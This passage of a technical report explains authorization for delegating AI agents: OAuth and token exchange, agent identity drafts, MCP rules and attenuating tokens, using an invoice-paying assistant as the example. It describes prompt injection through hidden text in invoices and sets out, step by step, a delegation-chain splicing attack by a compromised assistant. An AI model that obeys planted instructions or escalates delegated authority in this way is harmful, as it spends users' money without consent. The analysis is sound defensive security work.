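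The conference version, *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, meaning it argues for a course of action. The main text of the longer version contains no experiments. It supports the design with examples and the long record of OAuth and OpenID Connect, which is decent evidence for the underlying protocols but not for the new delegation token. The paper does not show how many users would understand what they sign, or how well services would handle agent descriptions that differ between vendors.

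South, Marro and colleagues discuss several drawbacks of their approach. Alice might have to authorize the assistant separately at every service, much as a person setting up a new email program has to log in to each account again. The assistant could skip the login and present only the delegation token, but the service would then have weaker assurance that the token is current. The OpenID Provider also takes part in each login, so it can see which services Alice's assistant visits and build a profile of her business. Using a different pseudonym for each service would reduce the tracking but make the system more complicated.

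Verifiable Credentials, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, would avoid some of this. They are signed statements that the holder presents directly, without a central provider, and the holder can reveal only the parts a service needs. But tested software for renewing and revoking tokens already exists for OpenID Connect, and developers would have to rebuild much of it for Verifiable Credentials. The paper therefore favors combining the two, for example by putting a Verifiable Credential with details about the agent inside its Agent-ID token.

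### The agent as a workload

Kasselman and colleagues start from the software rather than the user. In cloud computing, a workload is a running piece of software, such as a web server or a nightly backup job, and companies already have systems that give each workload an identity. The draft defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and a set of tools until it reaches a stopping point. The draft explains how to combine existing protocols, without adding a new one, into what it calls an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS).

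Each agent gets exactly one identifier, written like a web address. In SPIFFE, a widely used system for workload identity, the assistant's could be:

```
spiffe://assistant-vendor.example/customers/alice/assistant
```

The first part of the identifier names the trust domain, here the vendor, and the rest names the agent within it. Anyone can type an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential can be a certificate or a signed token and must have an expiry time.

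The assistant receives its first credential when it starts running. Before issuing it, the vendor's identity system examines evidence about the assistant and its surroundings. Kasselman and colleagues call this step posture assessment. The system might check which machine the assistant runs on, where its software came from, or whether the code matches a known version. If the evidence satisfies the vendor's policy, the system issues the credential, and it repeats the assessment when the credential needs renewal.

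If the assistant's credential is issued at 10:00 and lasts an hour, an attacker who copies the assistant's key at 10:15 can use it only until 11:00, even if nobody notices the theft. Kasselman and colleagues treat short lifetimes as an alternative to canceling stolen credentials one by one. This credential only proves which software is calling, though. To use Alice's account, the assistant needs a separate access token, which has its own expiry and is obtained through the steps at the start of this section.

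The draft forbids giving the language model access to any credential. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to copy the bank token into an email, the model has no token to copy. The ordinary software around the model holds the credentials and attaches them when the model requests a payment, which protects the token from theft but does not prevent its misuse.

The assistant can prove its identity to the bank when it connects or in each request it sends. In mutual TLS, the two sides exchange certificates while they set up the encrypted connection. This works well until a company puts a gateway or load balancer in front of the payment service. The encrypted connection often ends there, so the service behind it never receives the assistant's certificate. If the assistant signs each request instead, the proof passes through the gateway to the service.

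One of the draft's signing methods covers a digest of the request's body, unlike the DPoP proofs described in the first section. If something changed €650 to €6,500 in transit, the signature check would fail. However, a signed request isn't tied to one connection, so an attacker who captures it might send it again. Services guard against this by accepting each request only for a short time and refusing any whose unique identifier they have already seen.

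The draft also relies on someone translating the user's task into specific permissions before the agent asks for access. It leaves the method out of scope, so the translation errors described in the previous section can still occur.

By 9 September 2026, the IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a working group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The adopted text is a starting point that the group can still rewrite, and it is not yet a standard. The credential format it relies on was also unfinished that summer. Notes from the group's July IETF meeting record a lot of feedback on the format, though Brian Campbell, who presented the work, thought it needed cleaning up rather than a fresh start.

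### Naming the agent on the consent screen

Suppose Alice uses the assistant inside an office application that also hosts a travel-booking agent and a marketing agent. In an ordinary OAuth request, the application is the client. On its consent screen, the bank would ask Alice whether the office application may make payments, and the token would look the same whichever agent used it.

Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, propose two additions to fix this. The application includes a parameter called "requested_actor" in its first request, to identify the agent that will act:

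```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=office-app
  &scope=payments:write
  &requested_actor=invoice-assistant
  (and the usual security parameters)
```

The authorization server checks that it recognizes the agent. If Alice consents, the server issues an authorization code tied to her, the application and this particular agent. When the application redeems the code, it has to include an "actor_token", a credential that identifies the agent. The server rejects the request if that agent isn't the one tied to the code, so the marketing agent can't collect a token that Alice approved for the invoice assistant. The access token has separate claims for Alice, the application and the agent.

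The application can also wait until the assistant needs a permission before asking Alice for it. If the assistant tries to pay an invoice without sufficient permission, the bank returns an error that lists the missing scopes, and the application sends Alice to the consent screen, which names the assistant and asks her to approve those scopes.

How much this helps Alice depends on the consent screen. The draft allows the server to show one but doesn't require it, and only recommends that the screen name the agent. Even if it does, the name may not mean much to her. The agent in the draft's sample token is called "actor-finance-v1", and Alice could learn little from that name about who made the agent or what it does.

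The sample response also returns a bearer token, which the application, not the agent, holds and uses to call the bank. The agent's name in the token shows which agent the server authenticated when it issued the token. It doesn't prove that this agent asked for a given payment, because the application could use the same token for another agent's request. The bank would have to trust the application to use each token only for the agent it names, or require a proof that only the right agent can make.

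Senarath and Dissanayaka don't specify how an agent gets its actor token, though the security of their whole procedure depends on it. The short-lived workload credentials in the AIMS draft could fill that gap. But their proposal has stalled, at least formally. They published its second revision in August 2025, and it expired in February 2026.

Even if both designs succeeded, a bank would find the agent's name in different places. In the AIMS draft, the agent is the client, so its name appears under "client_id". In the consent-screen proposal, the application is the client and the agent's name appears under "act". A bank that looks only at "client_id" would record the invoice assistant under the first design and the office application under the second. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the delegated actor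 across different kinds of token, or to state what type of entity it is, and proposes a common format.

### When no user is present

Some agents don't work for a particular person. For example, a company might run an agent that checks its supplier list against a public business register every night. No one logs in or sees a consent screen. Under the AIMS draft, such an agent can use OAuth's client credentials grant, in which the agent authenticates with its own key and the authorization server applies its policies to decide what the agent may do. The resulting token represents the agent's own authority, not a user's.

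Alice's assistant is in a different position, even if it pays the invoices while she sleeps. South, Marro and colleagues note that a key requirement behind OAuth was that access could continue after the user went offline. If Alice approves the payments on Monday, the assistant can make them on Thursday night with a token that still names her.

If the assistant used its own token instead, the bank would have to give it standing permission to pay from her account. The vendor might then run one assistant with that permission for fifty customers' accounts. A confused or manipulated assistant could pay one customer's invoice from another customer's account, and the token wouldn't prevent this because it doesn't identify which customer the assistant is working for.

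An absent user may still have to decide something, such as whether to pay an invoice that has gone up by €100. The authorization server can notify Alice on her phone through the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) protocol, and she can approve the request there without giving the assistant her login details. Kasselman and colleagues insist that a "yes" in the assistant's own chat window doesn't count as authorization until the server has turned it into a grant, because a compromised assistant could report a "yes" that Alice never gave. They also concede that CIBA doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task, and that this may need more design work.

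### What the identifier leaves unknown

Suppose Alice approves the assistant on Monday. On Wednesday, its developer switches to a cheaper language model, rewrites its instructions for handling invoices, and adds a tool for reading supplier emails. The assistant keeps its identifier and continues to renew its credentials, and Alice's token still works. The bank sees no change, although the new model may be much easier to fool with a line of hidden text.

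Kasselman and colleagues keep an agent's identifier stable because permissions and audit records refer to it, and a new identifier for each software update would break those references. The vendor can use posture assessment to notice changes whenever a credential comes up for renewal, but the draft requires no particular check. The draft also treats the language model as a separate service that the agent calls, so a check of the assistant's own code could give the same result before and after another company updates the model.

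The three-token scheme could detect more. An Agent-ID token might list the model version, the tools and the known limitations, and a cautious bank could refuse versions it doesn't recognize. If the delegation token contains a hash of the Agent-ID token, any change to the description breaks the match, and Alice has to approve the assistant again. That would alert her to Wednesday's changes, but she would also have to sign after every minor update, which would add to her approval fatigue. The description is also only as reliable as whoever writes it. If a vendor changes the model without updating the token, the hash still matches.

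Even a complete and accurate description of the assistant would not cover the documents it reads. The same model with the same tools can pay Supplier B correctly and later follow an instruction hidden in Supplier C's invoice. Both requests would reach the bank with the same valid identity.

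## Passing authority on through the authorization server

When the assistant hands the payments to the payment agent, the bank needs to know that a second agent now acts for Alice and that its authority came through the first. One way to do this is to request a new token from the bank's authorization server at every hop. The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, RFC 8693, defines the request and the reply but leaves the server to decide whether to issue a token and how much authority it should carry.

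### The exchange step by step

The assistant calls the payment agent and includes a token that the bank's authorization server issued for this hop. Decoded, it reads:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "payment-agent",
  "sub": "alice",
  "exp": 1791565200,
  "scope": "accounts:read payments:write",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
}
```

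The "aud" (audience) claim addresses this token to the payment agent, so the bank's payment service would refuse it. The payment agent trades it in by sending the authorization server a request:

```
POST /token
(proof that the payment agent is the client)

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=(the token from the assistant)
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
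actor_token=(the payment agent's own credential)
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience=https://payments.bank.example
scope=payments:write
```

The subject token identifies the person for whom the payment agent is asking, here Alice. The actor token identifies the party that will use the new token. An agent may leave it out, but Jones and colleagues note that delegation is impossible without it, so the result would be impersonation. In the last two lines, the payment agent specifies where it wants to use the new token and for what. It asks for less authority than the assistant had, because it doesn't need to read Alice's account balance.

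The server then works through four steps:

1. It authenticates the payment agent. The standard lets each operator choose the method, and even whether to authenticate at all, but a server that skips this step lets anyone with a stolen token trade it for others.
2. It validates both tokens, for example by checking their signatures and expiry times. The exact checks depend on the type of token, and the standard doesn't list them.
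3. It decides under its own policy whether the payment agent may act for Alice and use the payment service.
4. It sets the scope and lifetime of the new token. If the scope differs from what the payment agent requested, the reply must state it.

If either token is invalid or the policy forbids the exchange, the payment agent gets an error. Otherwise it gets a token like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
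  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "exp": 1791543600,
  "scope": "payments:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

Alice is still the subject. The outer "act" claim identifies the payment agent as the current actor, and the nested one identifies the assistant as the previous actor. The token expires at 11:00 on Friday, six hours before the assistant's token does.

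### What the bank may do with the history

Jones and colleagues require the payment service to base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and they call the earlier actors "informational only". The bank can refuse the payment because the payment agent isn't on its list of approved agents, but not on the grounds that "assistant" appears in the nested claim, even if it has just learned of a security flaw in that assistant. To act on that knowledge, the bank would have to change its authorization server's policy to refuse the exchange.

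An "act" claim also holds only identity information. It has no place for the scope or expiry that each earlier agent had, so the finished token shows that the assistant was in the chain but not what it was allowed to do. The payment service can't verify from this token that authority narrowed along the chain, so it has to trust the authorization server for that.

Developers have found other gaps in the nested claim. While implementing the standard, Binula asked the IETF OAuth working group's mailing list whether a server should keep both entries when the same agent appears twice, or merge them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain over several exchanges. The draft proposes six profiles, some of which disclose the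 full chain and others only part.

### Who makes sure the authority narrows

RFC 8693 allows a server to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it. One of its three example exchanges returns a token that works at a single backend service for one minute, but the example doesn't show what the original token allowed. In both examples in the appendix, the new token has the same scopes as the subject token and expires later, by about 50 minutes in one and 59 in the other. Those subject tokens come from a different issuer and are used to identify the user, so it may be reasonable for the new token to last longer. But if Alice's bank copied the appendix, the payment agent could exchange a token at 16:59 on Friday and keep paying until 17:59, although the assistant's authority ended at 17:00.

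An operator who wants attenuation has to program it. If *S* is a set of permissions and *t* an expiry time, a suitable rule is

*S*new = *S*subject ∩ *S*requested ∩ *S*agent

*t*new ≤ *t*subject

where *S*agent is whatever the bank allows the payment agent to do for any customer. This resembles the intersection that Muruaga proposes, with the agent's own request added. A request for too much then does no harm, because the server discards the excess.

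The payment agent can also accidentally ask for more authority than it needs. If it lists two scopes and two services in one request, it asks for both scopes at both services, which makes four combinations when it may have needed only two. Jones and colleagues advise clients to be careful about how many services they name in one request.

The exchange could include Alice's payees and ceiling in the payment objects described earlier, but the bank's server would then need its own code to check whether one object is narrower than another. A bank that defined the fields itself could write that code.

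The standard doesn't link the two tokens after the exchange. If the server extends the assistant's token, the payment agent's token still expires at its original time, and canceling the assistant's token doesn't automatically cancel the payment agent's.

### Naming the next agent in advance

The "may_act" claim in the assistant's token names a party that may become the actor for the token's subject. When the exchange request arrives, the server can compare this name with the one in the actor token. If the assistant had sent the token to a travel-booking agent instead, the names would differ and the server could refuse the exchange.

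A server doesn't have to include "may_act" in its tokens or enforce it. The claim can only identify a party, so it can't limit the payment agent to €650 or to Friday morning. Those limits have to go elsewhere in the token. A server that uses the claim also has to identify the next party when it issues the token. That suits Alice's chain, which is the same every week, but not an assistant that looks for helpers while it works.

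### A server call at every hop

In a discussion on the OAuth mailing list, Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) described the drawbacks of involving the authorization server in every hand-over. Each hop adds a round trip to the server, and an agent can't start its part of the task until the reply arrives. The server also needs to be more reliable than when it handled only people's logins, because an outage now stops agents from handing work to one another as well as blocking new logins. Devices with poor connections may not reach the server at all.

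The exchanges add little delay for Alice's three invoices. If the payment agent starts a helper for each invoice, each helper needs its own exchange, but the three exchanges can run at the same time. A deep chain is slower than a wide one because each agent has to wait for the exchange before it.

Each hand-over requires a call to the authorization server, so the server can refuse it before it takes effect. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens can be passed on without this call, so the server isn't notified when a hand-over happens.

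### When a tool server calls another service

The payment agent may reach the bank through a tool server, a program that offers agents functions such as "create payment". Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The 28 July 2026 revision of MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A server reached over the web should follow MCP's OAuth rules if it supports authorization. A server that runs as a local process should take its credentials from its environment instead of following those rules.

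Under these rules, the payment agent is an OAuth client and the tool server is a resource server. When the payment agent requests a token, it must state which tool server the token is for. The tool server must check that the token was issued for it, and it must not "accept or transit any other tokens".

The tool server has to call the bank to move the money. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing on the token it received from the payment agent. The server may act as an OAuth client of the bank, but it needs a separate token from the bank's authorization server to do so. A thief who copies the payment agent's token from the tool server's logs therefore can't use it at the bank.

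The rule on forwarding doesn't require the new token to be narrower. A tool server could follow it by accepting a token limited to one €400 payment and then calling the bank with its own token, which covers all of Alice's payments. The tool server would then have to refuse a €700 request from the payment agent itself, and a fault in its code would expose the broader authority. An exchange under RFC 8693 could produce a suitably narrow token for the bank if the authorization server applied an intersection rule like the one above.

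Permissions can also build up during a session. If the tool server rejects a call for lack of scope, then under the protocol the client requests the missing scopes together with all those it requested earlier, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. But a payment agent that started by reading balances would end up with one token for both reading and paying.

Some tool servers use one fixed client identifier at the bank for every application that calls them. The bank can't tell these applications apart, and an attacker with a stolen authorization code could get a token without the user's consent. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol also requires such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered application before it forwards her to the bank.

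Apollo GraphQL's MCP server forwards clients' tokens to the services behind it despite the ban, and the company acknowledges on its *Limitations* page that this may conflict with the specification. It does so because many organizations have services that read the original token to identify the user and determine which customer's data she may see. A delegation token from an exchange would also identify the user, since Alice remains in the "sub" claim, but the organizations would have to set up those exchanges and make their older services accept the new tokens.

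### Joining tokens from different chains

Chhaya had opened the mailing-list discussion with a write-up dated 26 February 2026, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. He prepared it with the AI models Claude and Gemini, which he also used for what he calls independent validation. He argues from the text of the standard and reports no attack on a running server.

Suppose another customer, Bob, has a refund agent that returns money to his own customers, and an attacker has taken over Alice's assistant. The attack would go as follows:

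1. The assistant already has a token for Alice.
2. It obtains a credential that identifies the refund agent. The attacker might copy one from a shared log, or control the refund agent too and have it log in normally.
3. The assistant sends the authorization server Alice's token as the subject token and the refund agent's credential as the actor token.
4. The server finds both valid and issues a token that names Alice as the subject, the refund agent as the current actor and the assistant as the actor before it.

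RFC 8693 does not require the server to check whether the two tokens belong to the same task. Chhaya describes the result as a chain that never occurred, because the refund agent had only worked for Bob. He rates the weakness critical for systems that rely on the chain in authorization decisions.

Whether the recorded history is false depends on what the attacker controls.

| What the attacker has | What the new token records | Is it true? |
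|---|---|---|
| The assistant and the refund agent | The assistant passed Alice's authority to the refund agent | Yes, but nobody authorized it |
| The assistant and a copy of the refund agent's credential | The refund agent is acting for Alice | No, the attacker is |
| Copies of Alice's token and the refund agent's credential | The assistant passed authority to the refund agent, which is now acting | No, neither agent took part |

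If the attacker controls both agents, the history in the token is accurate, because the assistant did have authority from Alice and did hand it to the refund agent. The fault is that the server allowed a hand-over that neither Alice nor the bank had agreed to. Calling the chain fabricated wrongly suggests that better record-keeping would fix the problem, when the server needed a reason to refuse the hand-over.

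The history is false in the other two cases because the attacker stole a credential. Proof of possession would help with both, because copying a credential doesn't give the attacker the refund agent's private key.

The write-up's summary also overstates what its procedure lets an attacker do. In the procedure above, the attacker chooses only which actor the server adds next. The summary describes an attacker who recombines steps from several tokens because nothing protects the individual steps. But the server's signature covers the whole token, including the nested claims, so an attacker can't move an entry from Bob's token into Alice's.

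The assistant could already spend Alice's money, and a token with the same scope in the refund agent's name doesn't let it spend more. The danger arises when a service gives the refund agent special privileges, such as sending money without a second confirmation. The attacker can then use those privileges on Alice's account, which no single agent could do before.

One of the write-up's scenarios shows this dependence. A release manager's agents are allowed to install software on a test system, while a rollback agent, working for the engineer on call, is allowed to change the live system. Splicing puts the rollback agent into the release manager's chain. Chhaya concludes that the attacker could change the live system without the usual approvals. But if the server limits each new token to the subject token's scope, the rollback agent gets permission only for the test system. The attack succeeds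 if the server adds scopes based on the actor's identity, or if the live system trusts the rollback agent by name.

### Objections and replies

Chhaya's write-up anticipates three objections. One is that RFC 8693 already calls earlier actors informational, so a service that relies on them has its own bug. He answers that identity data never stays informational for long, because auditors use the logs and policy software checks how many hops a request has passed through or whether a person was involved. He is right about audits, since the standard's rule about earlier actors covers only access decisions. He could have answered more simply that the doubtful entry in a spliced token, the refund agent, is the current actor, which the standard allows services to consider.

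Another objection is that everyone in OAuth has to trust the authorization server anyway. Chhaya replies that the server in his attack is honest and works as designed, but a compromised agent gives it a mismatched pair of tokens. In his view, the problem grows when a chain passes through several servers, none of which sees all of it. His reply holds, but an honest server can still check who may receive a delegation. Under RFC 8693, servers are expected to authenticate clients partly for this reason.

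The last objection is that unprotected steps are useful because a server can remove some of them for privacy. A supplier's service, for example, might not need to know which software company makes Alice's assistant. Chhaya would replace a removed step with a signed statement that someone removed it, so a recipient can tell redaction from tampering. This would hide the agent's identity but still reveal that there was another agent.

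The replies on the list dealt more with what servers should do. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who co-wrote the consent-screen proposal described in the previous section, agreed that there was a gap. In the discussion with Chhaya, she objected to listing every permitted actor at the start, because an agent may only discover during a task which helpers it needs. She suggested an intermediate step where the agent asks the server for a token addressed to a particular helper. The server would check its policy, or ask the user, before issuing the token. During the token exchange, the subject token's audience would have to match the actor token's subject.

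This check would stop the attack on Alice because the assistant's token names the payment agent as its audience, which doesn't match the refund agent's credential. Chhaya pointed out that the assistant might first ask the server for a token addressed to the refund agent. If the server issued one without checking its policy, the attack would still work. He also described practical difficulties. A payment agent may run as fifty copies with separate identifiers, for example, so the server must be able to identify "payment-agent-47" as an instance of "payment-agent". The check is also weaker when a token names several audiences, and it can't be done when the token names none.

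Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services accepted that the standard needs more security guidance but doubted that it needs more mandatory rules. He argued that agents choose their path as they go, so a server can't know in advance every party to which they might delegate, and that each server should therefore judge the risk of an exchange. Chhaya agreed for complicated cases but replied that operators can't weigh a risk they have never heard of, and asked for the standard to name the attacks. He also said that to his knowledge no mainstream authorization server checks the integrity of a delegation chain, though he offered no survey to support this.

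### The Microsoft precedent

Chhaya's first message cited CVE-2025-55241 as a real-world precedent. This vulnerability in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organizations, involved actor tokens and allowed an attacker to impersonate users in other organizations. Microsoft fixed it in July 2025.

Lombardo found two causes. Entra's actor tokens sat inside an unsigned JSON Web Token, and the Azure AD Graph service didn't check that the organization named in the token was the one whose data the caller wanted. An attacker could therefore edit the token. A splicing attack, by contrast, uses only unedited tokens that the server has signed. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than he had first suggested.

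The case still works as an analogy because it shows that failing to check where a token belongs can have severe results in a widely used product. It isn't an instance of splicing, though, and neither the write-up nor the list messages identify any real-world instance of it.

### What each remedy proves

The proposed remedies produce different kinds of evidence, and some that sound strong wouldn't have stopped the compromised assistant.

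The "may_act" claim is the simplest option. If Alice's token names only the payment agent and the server enforces the claim, the server refuses the refund agent. The claim proves that the named agent was eligible to act for Alice, but not that a particular hand-over was part of her task. It also doesn't help if the payment agent is compromised.

Chhaya's write-up also recommends a ledger, a record of delegations kept on a server, against which others can check a token's chain. If the server adds an entry after each exchange, it will also record the spliced exchange, because it did process it, and a later check will find a matching entry and pass. To stop the attack, the ledger needs entries from before the exchange that list the hand-overs Alice or the bank has approved.

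For each hop, the server can sign a statement such as "the assistant delegated to the payment agent at 08:00, with this scope", which Chhaya calls a delegation receipt. A recipient can check the receipt without calling the server. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a set of such receipts as an optional addition to McGuinness's common format for actor claims. A receipt proves that the server accepted the hand-over, but an honest server that accepts a mismatched pair would sign a receipt for that too. Chhaya similarly recommends checks at the exchange for prevention and receipts for evidence afterwards.

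### The delegation_chain proposal

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, combine signed records with stricter checks. Their individual IETF draft, draft-liu-oauth-chain-delegation, dates from June 2026, and its authors work for Alibaba, Cisco and Okta. It keeps the "act" claim to identify the current actor and adds a claim called "delegation_chain", a list of hand-overs with the most recent first. Alice's token would contain one record:

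```
"delegation_chain": [
  {
    "delegator_id": "spiffe://assistant-vendor.example/customers/alice/assistant",
    "delegatee_id": "spiffe://payments-vendor.example/payment-agent",
    "delegation_timestamp": 1791532800,
    "scope": "payments:write",
    "operation_summary": "Pay three supplier invoices",
    "delegator_signature": "(the assistant's signature)",
    "as_signature": "(the authorization server's signature)"
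  }
]
```

An optional field can hold a detailed policy, such as Alice's list of payees and her ceiling. In this design, the assistant starts the exchange and names the payment agent in its request. The server must confirm that the assistant's token is valid and permits delegation, that the requested scope is no wider than the assistant's, and that the payment agent is genuine and active. These checks make attenuation a requirement of the protocol rather than a local policy.

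The payment service then verifies the server's signature on each record and confirms that the agent receiving authority in one record is the agent passing it on in the next. The latest recipient must match both the current actor in the "act" claim and the party presenting the token. The service must also confirm that the scope never widens from one record to the next. But the scope field is optional, and the service normally sees only the final token. If the records omit their scopes, the service cannot check this itself and again depends on the authorization server.

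Detailed policies are harder to compare than lists of scopes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, for an expressive policy language, there may be no program that can always decide whether one policy is narrower than another. They allow the service to accept the server's signature as evidence that the server compared the policies.

The assistant's signature proves that the holder of the assistant's key agreed to this hand-over, which a server-signed receipt can't prove. A thief with a copy of Alice's token but not the key couldn't produce it. According to the draft, the second signature also prevents a compromised server from inventing delegations. That holds only if the payment service requires the signature, because the draft only recommends it and a dishonest server could leave it out. The draft also lists no request parameter for sending the signature to the server, so developers would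 have to agree on one.

A compromised assistant would still sign the hand-over to the refund agent, and the record would pass every signature check. The draft's better defense is its advice that the server ask Alice before the assistant delegates to an agent she hasn't approved. If she recognizes that the refund agent has no reason to handle her invoices, she can stop the attack.

| Remedy | What it proves | If the compromised assistant brings in the refund agent |
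|---|---|---|
| "may_act", enforced | The named agent was eligible to act for Alice | The server refuses |
| Ledger written after each exchange | The server processed the hand-over | The ledger records it |
| Ledger of approvals made beforehand | Alice or the bank approved the hand-over | The server refuses |
| Receipt signed by the server | The server accepted the hand-over | The server signs it |
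| "delegation_chain" with both signatures | The server and the assistant's key both accepted it | Both sign, unless Alice or the server's policy intervenes |

Liu and colleagues recommend asking the user to approve every high-risk operation, including financial transactions, even when the user has approved the agent before. Alice would then see a prompt each time the assistant delegates a payment, which could cause approval fatigue. The draft lets the server skip the prompt if she has given a standing authorization for that kind of delegation. She could approve the payment agent once, for supplier payments within her limits, and the bank would ask her again only when the assistant tries to use a different agent.

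Each record also adds roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token, which is sent with every request, so five hops add 2.5 to 5 kilobytes. Web proxies commonly limit a request's headers to 8 kilobytes in total. The draft recommends a maximum of five hops and allows a token to contain a reference to a chain stored at the authorization server. A reference keeps the token small, but the payment service has to make another call to fetch the chain.

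## Narrowing a credential without contacting the server

Token exchange involves the authorization server in every hand-over. The assistant could instead write the payment agent's token itself, in a form that lets the bank check later that the new token grants no more than the old one. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), an individual IETF draft, specifies a way to do this. Its author works for Tenuo, which provides the reference implementation.

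### The root token

The chain still starts at a server. The root issuer, here the bank's authorization server, signs the first token, called the root token, and sends it to the assistant. The assistant includes its public key in the request, and the server puts that key in the token. Decoded, the root token might read:

```
{
  "jti": "root-friday",
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "iat": 1791532800,
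  "exp": 1791565200,
  "del_depth": 0,
  "del_max_depth": 2,
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the assistant's public key)" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "pay_invoice": {
        "payee": { "constraint_type": "one_of",
                   "values": ["(A's IBAN)", "(B's IBAN)", "(C's IBAN)"] },
        "amount_eur": { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 2000 }
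      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The "cnf" (confirmation) claim contains the holder's public key. Only the party with the matching private key may use the token or derive another from it. "del_depth" gives the token's position in the chain, counting from zero, and "del_max_depth" gives the deepest position allowed. The "tools" object lists each permitted tool and a constraint for each of its arguments. The amount has a lower bound because a range with only a maximum would also accept negative numbers.

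Like the argument rule in the second section, the token limits each call to €2,000 but doesn't keep a running total.

Once a tool has any constraint, the payment service must refuse a call that omits a constrained argument or includes an argument the token doesn't list. If the bank later introduces an optional "urgent" argument, the assistant can't use it with this token. To allow any value for an argument, the issuer must list that argument with a "wildcard" constraint.

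The token identifies payees by account number rather than name because the draft makes each tool responsible for determining which resource a value refers to. If the token listed "Supplier C" and a fraudster changed that supplier's account number in the bank's address book, a payment to the new account would still satisfy the constraint.

Unlike an exchanged token, this one has no "sub" claim to identify Alice. Niyikiza omits it because any holder along the chain could write any name there. The bank still needs to know which account to debit, so it could make that account another constrained argument. It could also add a claim of its own, but the draft has no rule for carrying such claims from one token to the next.

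### Deriving the payment agent's token

At 9:00 on Friday, the assistant wants the payment agent to pay Supplier C's €700 invoice. It writes a child token and signs it with its own private key, without contacting the bank:

```
{
  "jti": "child-c",
  "iss": "(fingerprint of the assistant's key)",
  "iat": 1791536400,
  "exp": 1791543600,
  "del_depth": 1,
  "del_max_depth": 1,
  "par_hash": "(hash of the root token)",
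  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the payment agent's public key)" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "pay_invoice": {
        "payee": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "(C's IBAN)" },
        "amount_eur": { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 700 }
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

This token allows one payee instead of three and at most €700 a call, and it expires at 11:00 instead of 17:00. Its depth already equals its maximum, so the payment agent can't derive another token from it. The assistant sends both tokens to the payment agent because the bank will need the whole chain.

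The draft lists six invariants, conditions that every valid chain must satisfy:

| Invariant | Condition | In Alice's chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delegation authority | The parent's holder signed the child | The assistant's key signed the child |
| 2. Depth | The child is exactly one step deeper, and no token exceeds or raises the maximum | The depth goes from 0 to 1, and the maximum falls from 2 to 1 |
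| 3. Lifetime | The child expires no later than its parent | 11:00 is before 17:00 |
| 4. Capability | The child allows no call that its parent forbids | One listed payee, €700 instead of €2,000 |
| 5. Linkage | The child contains a hash of its parent | "par_hash" matches the root token |
| 6. Proof of possession | The presenter holds the key in the last token | The payment agent signs a proof for each call |

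The parent hash ties the child token to one specific root, which the assistant's signature alone doesn't do. Suppose the assistant also holds a root token for next week's invoices. Without the hash, the payment agent could attach this week's child to next week's root, and every other check might pass. The agent couldn't spend more that way, but the bank would record the payment under the wrong grant, and canceling this week's root wouldn't stop the payment.

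The hash therefore prevents one kind of chain splicing, but it wouldn't stop a compromised assistant from bringing in Bob's refund agent, because the assistant could sign a new child containing the refund agent's key. The root issuer can limit the number of hand-overs, but the draft has no field for limiting who receives the authority.

A low depth limit isn't always safer. If the payment agent can't derive tokens for its helpers, its developer may let them share the agent's token and key. Niyikiza therefore advises issuers to allow enough depth for the expected work.

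### Three children the bank must refuse

| Child token | What is wrong | Invariant broken |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier C, up to €2,500 a call, until 11:00 | It allows a €2,200 payment, which the root forbids | Capability |
| No payee constraint, up to €700 a call, until 11:00 | It doesn't constrain the same arguments as the root | Capability |
| Supplier C, up to €700 a call, until 18:00 | It allows a payment at 17:30, after the root has expired | Lifetime |

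The second token authorizes no payments, even though it looks like permission to pay anyone. The bank would refuse any call that includes a payee, because the token doesn't list that argument, and the root forbids any call without one. The draft avoids such cases by requiring a child to constrain exactly the same arguments as its parent, unless the parent left the tool unconstrained. The assistant therefore has to repeat the list of three suppliers to let the payment agent choose among them.

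The assistant can sign these three tokens, and the bank refuses one only when the payment agent presents it, so a fault in the assistant could go unnoticed until a payment fails. The payment agent can avoid this by checking the chain on receipt, since it has all the tokens and the bank's key is public.

### The subsumption test

To check the capability invariant, the bank compares the child's constraint on each argument with its parent's. The parent must accept every value *v* that the child accepts:

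for all *v*: child accepts *v* ⇒ parent accepts *v*

In this subsumption test, the bank compares the constraints because it can't try every possible value. For two ranges, it compares the endpoints. For two lists of permitted values, it checks that every value on the child's list is also on the parent's. For two lists of forbidden values, it checks that every value on the parent's list is also on the child's.

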